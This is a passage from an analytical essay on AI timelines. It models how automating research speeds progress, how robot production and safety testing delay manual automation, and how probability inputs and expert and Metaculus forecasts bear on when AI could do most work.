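| Share of the work AI takes over | Overall speed if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed if AI takes no time at all |
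|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Nearly all of the speedup from automating research comes from automating the last tasks. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, but going from 90% to 99% can multiply it by ten. The pace of research therefore depends most on the last tasks that people still do, which is another case of the weakest ability holding back the whole.

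Judgment currently seems to limit AI's ability to do research alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and newer models may do better. But the result fits METR's finding that models did worse on work that a program can't easily grade, and it shows why a count of merged code overstates how much research AI can do alone.

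Computing power is the other limit. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, making the rest of their work instant would only double their speed. Choosing experiments more carefully and running more small ones would help, as optimists argue, but the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that it would help least with the most valuable ideas, because their gains appear only at large scale. A company would still have to decide which of many modest-looking results to test in a large training run.

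Any speedup from automating AI research is not yet visible in the trend. In Epoch's data up to the start of September 2026, just before GPT-6 Astra came out, the record followed a straight line, and no model released in July or August beat the one from June. This is only weak evidence against a coming acceleration. Developers began work on those models months earlier, when Claude led hardly any of Anthropic's research, and human researchers may have been finding each further gain harder to achieve. If automation is speeding up progress, later models should land above the line.

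### Robots take longer than downloads

If a laboratory solved lasting learning tomorrow, every office with an internet connection could have the new model within weeks. Ana would have to wait longer for her robot, because somebody would first have to build it.

If companies had 10,000 suitable robots when the software arrived and doubled that number every year, they would need 6.6 years to reach a million and 13 years to reach 100 million. Tripling it every year would shorten this to about 4 and 8 years. A sudden advance in software would attract money and might produce better factory designs, but the factories would still need land, machine tools, motors and trained staff, and their suppliers would also have to expand.

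Testing takes time too. To show with 95% confidence that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, its maker needs about 3 million hours of operation without a serious injury. A thousand robots working 3,000 hours a year each would take a year to reach that total, and a hundred robots would take ten. If the maker changes the software substantially during testing, some of the evidence no longer applies. Simulation can find many faults beforehand, but it can't fully replace tests in real homes.

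The same delay slows research on robots. An AI researcher can try a thousand versions of a program at once, but ten robots would need about 42 hours to cook a thousand pots of lentils at 25 minutes each. The research multiplier is therefore smaller for manual skills than for software, even if AI does all the thinking.

Better software could be applied to some manual work faster in two ways. First, robots already in use could download it. Experiments with remote control show that their arms can do more than their present controllers achieve. Second, a model could guide a person. Ana's cousin, wearing a camera and an earphone, could repair her boiler by following instructions from a model that recognised every part. This would spread expert skill within weeks, but a person would still have to do the physical work.

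## Turning these judgments into a date

Most of the obstacles look like engineering problems, but learning on the job may need a new idea. A forecaster can assign each possibility a probability and combine the probabilities. The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, but the calculation shows which matter most.

### A ten-year calculation

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 wants to know how likely it is that AI will be able to do most computer-based work within ten years. Manual work needs a separate adjustment, described later.

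1. She gives a 40% chance that known methods are enough. In that case, she expects a constant yearly chance of success and even odds within five years, which works out at about 13% a year. The chance of still having failed halves every five years, so it is 25% after ten years, and the chance of success is 75%.
2. She gives a 60% chance that one idea is missing. Researchers have a 10% chance of finding it each year, and developers then need three years to turn it into a working system. To finish within ten years, researchers must find the idea in the first seven. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%.
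3. She combines the two: 0.40 × 75% + 0.60 × 52% = 61%.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Known methods have a 60% chance of being enough | 66% |
| Known methods take a median of ten years | 51% |
| The yearly chance of finding the idea is 20% | 77% |
| The yearly chance of finding the idea is 5% | 48% |
| Two ideas are missing, and researchers look for both at once | 46% |
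| Two ideas are missing, and the second search can't start until the first succeeds | 39% |

The forecast depends most on how many ideas are missing and how fast researchers find them. People argue more about whether known methods will be enough, but raising that probability from 40% to 60% adds only 5 percentage points to the forecast, because researchers would probably find a single missing idea in time anyway. If they had to find two ideas, one after the other, the same change would add 12 points.

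The figure for two simultaneous searches assumes that success in one doesn't change the chance of success in the other. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the chances of many steps, and a reader objected that this is valid only if the steps are independent. The same objection applies here, because if AI speeds up all research, both ideas will tend to come early together, and the right figure lies between 46% and 61%.

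The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that the engineering always takes exactly three years after a discovery. If the engineering had a median time of five years and a constant chance of being completed each year, as with known methods, the total would fall from 61% to 49%.

### What experts told Alexander Kruel

Starting in 2011, Alexander Kruel asked 37 experts when AI would match people, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), 20 of them gave full numerical answers. Their median dates were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%.

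The individual answers behind these medians varied widely. Richard Loosemore, who worked on general AI, gave even odds by 2020, and the computer scientist Kevin Korb gave even odds by 2200. Kruel also changed the question over time, asking some people about "roughly human-level machine intelligence" and others about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, a definition that leaves out manual work and most dealings with people. He wrote to well-known researchers and people his readers suggested, so his sample wasn't representative.

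The 10% date, 2025, has now passed, but this hardly counts against the group, since a 10% chance by 2025 also means a 90% chance that it wouldn't happen by then. Someone with the median view who had learned nothing else since would lower the chance by 2035 from 50% to (50 − 10)/90, or about 44%.

In practice, researchers learned a great deal more and moved their dates earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

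### Do milestones help?

Kruel also asked some of the experts what milestone would make them expect human-level AI within five years. The table compares four of their answers with what has happened since.

| Expert | Milestone | Progress so far | Date it would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hector Levesque | Reading comprehension of a ten-year-old | GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in 2025 | 2030 |
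| Tim Finin | A well-constructed, open-ended Turing test | A model passed a five-minute version in 2025 | 2030, if that counts |
| Brandon Rohrer | A robot that learns from experience in a complex, unstructured place | Partly reached | About 20 years after it is reached |
| Richard Carrier | A robot cat that behaves exactly like a real one | Not reached | None yet |

Levesque's milestone shows how much the predicted date depends on the choice of test. He also proposed the Winograd schemas, which language models solved in 2019. If solving them had counted as reading like a ten-year-old, human-level AI would have been due by 2024.

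Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, set a stricter condition than the test that AI has passed. In that test, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with both a person and a model, then say which was human. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Five minutes is too short to test whether a model could remember a friend's troubles from last month.

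Rohrer, a roboticist, thought his milestone might mean human-level AI was still 20 years away. Robots from Physical Intelligence have improved through practice on real tasks, but no developer has shown one that keeps learning for months in someone's home. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, give a 74% chance that by 2030 there will be a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks and costs about $20,000. According to the site, this forecast partly reflects uncertainty about what would count as such a robot.

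Carrier, a historian, was inconsistent about his milestone. He said a robot cat would be a sign that human-level AI was five years off, but then put the chance of human-level AI arriving within five years of AI as capable as a well-trained dog at only 10%. The robot cat might also come too late to be a warning. AI has already won gold medals in mathematics, and it could learn most office jobs before anyone builds a machine that can hunt a mouse under Ana's sofa.

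The AI researcher Pat Hayes rejected the question: "There are no 'milestones' in AI." He expected slow, steady progress and thought "human-level" meant little, since machines were already better than people in some ways and worse in others. Progress has been much faster than he expected, but the uneven abilities of current models support his view of "human-level". Models have passed reading tests and short Turing tests without acquiring the other abilities people expected to come with them.

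Hayes goes too far, though, because a milestone can still be useful if it tests the ability that is holding back the others. Rohrer's milestone comes closest to this, whereas improving AI's reading would now add little.

### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its latest update in August. The table shows their forecasts alongside two from Metaculus's July 2026 list of questions.

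| Forecast | What AI must do | Physical work | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Excluded | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Same survey, superforecasters | The same | Excluded | Median 2047, on the same condition |
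| AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead | Be so useful at coding that a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up | Excluded | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a Turing test, a common-sense test and a maths exam, and learn a video game | Excluded | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Pass a two-hour Turing test and tests of knowledge and coding, and assemble a model car from instructions | A little | October 2032 |

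The institute's 2050 date is conditional. Its median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. The experts' conditional chances were 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chances are about 20% and 60%. This puts the date by which the median expert thinks AGI is more likely than not in the late 2050s.

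These experts may be too cautious about the near term. They expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and gave even odds of it reaching eight hours by 2030. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview (Naam's essay gives 4 hours). Second-hand reports suggest that the 50% horizon is already about 40 hours. If so, the 80% horizon is between about 6 hours (assuming the failure pattern of a typical AI agent) and 13 hours (assuming a constant failure rate).

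The AI Futures Project forecasts when what it calls an Automated Coder will arrive, a much narrower target than general AI. One of its methods uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates uplift at 2 now and 20 for the Automated Coder, and expects uplift minus 1 to double every five months. That difference would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

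That date depends heavily on the starting value. METR measured values from 1.04 to 1.2 but thought they were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which Kokotajlo thinks is probably too high. A starting value of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and a value of 4 moves it to about September 2027. Kokotajlo's overall median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). All the project's August forecasts assume progress is as fast as technically feasible, so a long pause or strict regulation would make them too early.

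Halstead's two probabilities also allow for an unexpected obstacle. A 60% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 implies a chance of roughly 24% a year. The rise to 80% over the following five years implies only about 13% a year, so he would become less optimistic if it hadn't arrived by January 2030.

Metaculus's date for the fuller target has moved only slightly this year. In early 2026, Metaculus gave even odds of reaching that target by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

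### Physical work or missing ideas?

The institute's experts expect AGI much later than the other forecasters do, partly because their definition is strict. It covers every non-physical occupation and requires AI to beat very good professionals. The rest of the gap probably reflects different beliefs about how much AI still lacks. Physical work can't explain the gap, since the institute's definition excludes it, and the only target in the table that includes any, Metaculus's model car, has a median date of 2032.

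The ten-year calculation gives an idea of how large that difference could be. Suppose known methods have only a 15% chance of being enough, and that otherwise researchers need two ideas in sequence, with a 5% chance of finding each in any year. With three years of engineering at the end, the chance of success is 20% by 2039, 39% by 2050 and 61% by 2065, all within about a percentage point of the experts' 20%, 40% and 60%. A forecaster who thought two hard discoveries were probably needed would therefore reach the experts' dates without being especially pessimistic about robots. The experts may not reason this way, though, because much slower engineering could produce similar numbers.

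The next table assumes that machines master manual work four years after computer-based work. This gap is based on Metaculus's two dates, which are about four years apart. Only the later target includes assembling something, although that target is also harder in other ways.

| Assumption about missing ideas | Most computer-based work within ten years | Most manual work as well |
|---|---|---|
| Known methods are certainly enough | 75% | 56% |
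| Original inputs | 61% | 39% |
| Inputs that match the institute's experts | 15% | 9% |

In this model, beliefs about missing ideas move the estimate by up to 60 points, while the four-year delay for manual work lowers it by 6 to 22 points. The delay still makes a large difference to the estimate of someone who thinks few ideas are missing. With the original inputs, it lowers the estimate as much as adding a second missing idea that must come after the first.

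A forecast for ordinary homes would have to be later still, because companies would first have to build the robots (Denain and Rivière, 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*). Brooks says technologies such as electricity and container shipping reshaped the economy only after more than 50 years of continuous use at scale. His examples are good evidence about whole economies, but they don't show how long it will take to build the first robot that can cook with Ana.

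The wording of a question can change the answer even more. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time needed for deployment. However, the survey told people to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks.

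Better definitions wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

### What should change the estimate

New evidence should change a particular input, and the calculation then gives the size of the effect. For example, suppose that in the six-month video-editing test of learning on the job, the copy that retrains every night is four times as likely to keep improving if known methods are enough as if an idea is missing. If it does keep improving, the probability that known methods are enough rises from 40% to 73%, because the odds go from 40:60 to 160:60.

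| Observation | Change in the model | New estimate (from 61% unless stated) |
|---|---|---|
| The retrained copy keeps improving and retains its old skills | Known methods are enough: 40% to 73% | 69% |
| It stalls, and more computing doesn't help | Known methods are enough: 40% to 14% | 55% |
| AI makes the search for new ideas twice as fast | Yearly chance of the idea: 10% to 20% | 77% |
| Independent groups confirm that someone has found the missing idea | Only engineering remains | 90% |
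| Tests reveal a second, separate conceptual gap | Two ideas instead of one | 39–46% |
| A robot reliably passes the whole kitchen test in unfamiliar homes | Delay for manual work: four years to two | Manual work included: 39% to 51% |

The 90% estimate assumes the engineering takes three years. If the median were five years instead, confirming the missing idea would raise the estimate only to 75%.

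Evidence that AI is speeding up research deserves particular attention because it could arrive soon. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The week-long tasks and Anthropic's 26% share reported this year are some way towards both. Automating half the work at most doubles the speed of research, so even meeting the second condition would justify a figure only slightly higher than the 77% in the table.

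A new record on a familiar benchmark should usually not change the estimated date, and neither should a new prediction from the head of an AI company, unless it comes with new results.

A lack of progress is also evidence. If three years passed with neither success nor a discovery, the chance of success by the end of 2036 would fall from 61% to 45%. But the model would again give 61% for the next ten years, because it assumes that the yearly chances never change. A forecaster who used it this way could keep predicting for decades that AGI would arrive within ten years.

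To avoid that, she has to revise her view of how hard the discovery is as years pass without it. Suppose she starts out thinking the yearly chance of discovery is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. After three years without a discovery, she should be 63% confident that it is 5%.
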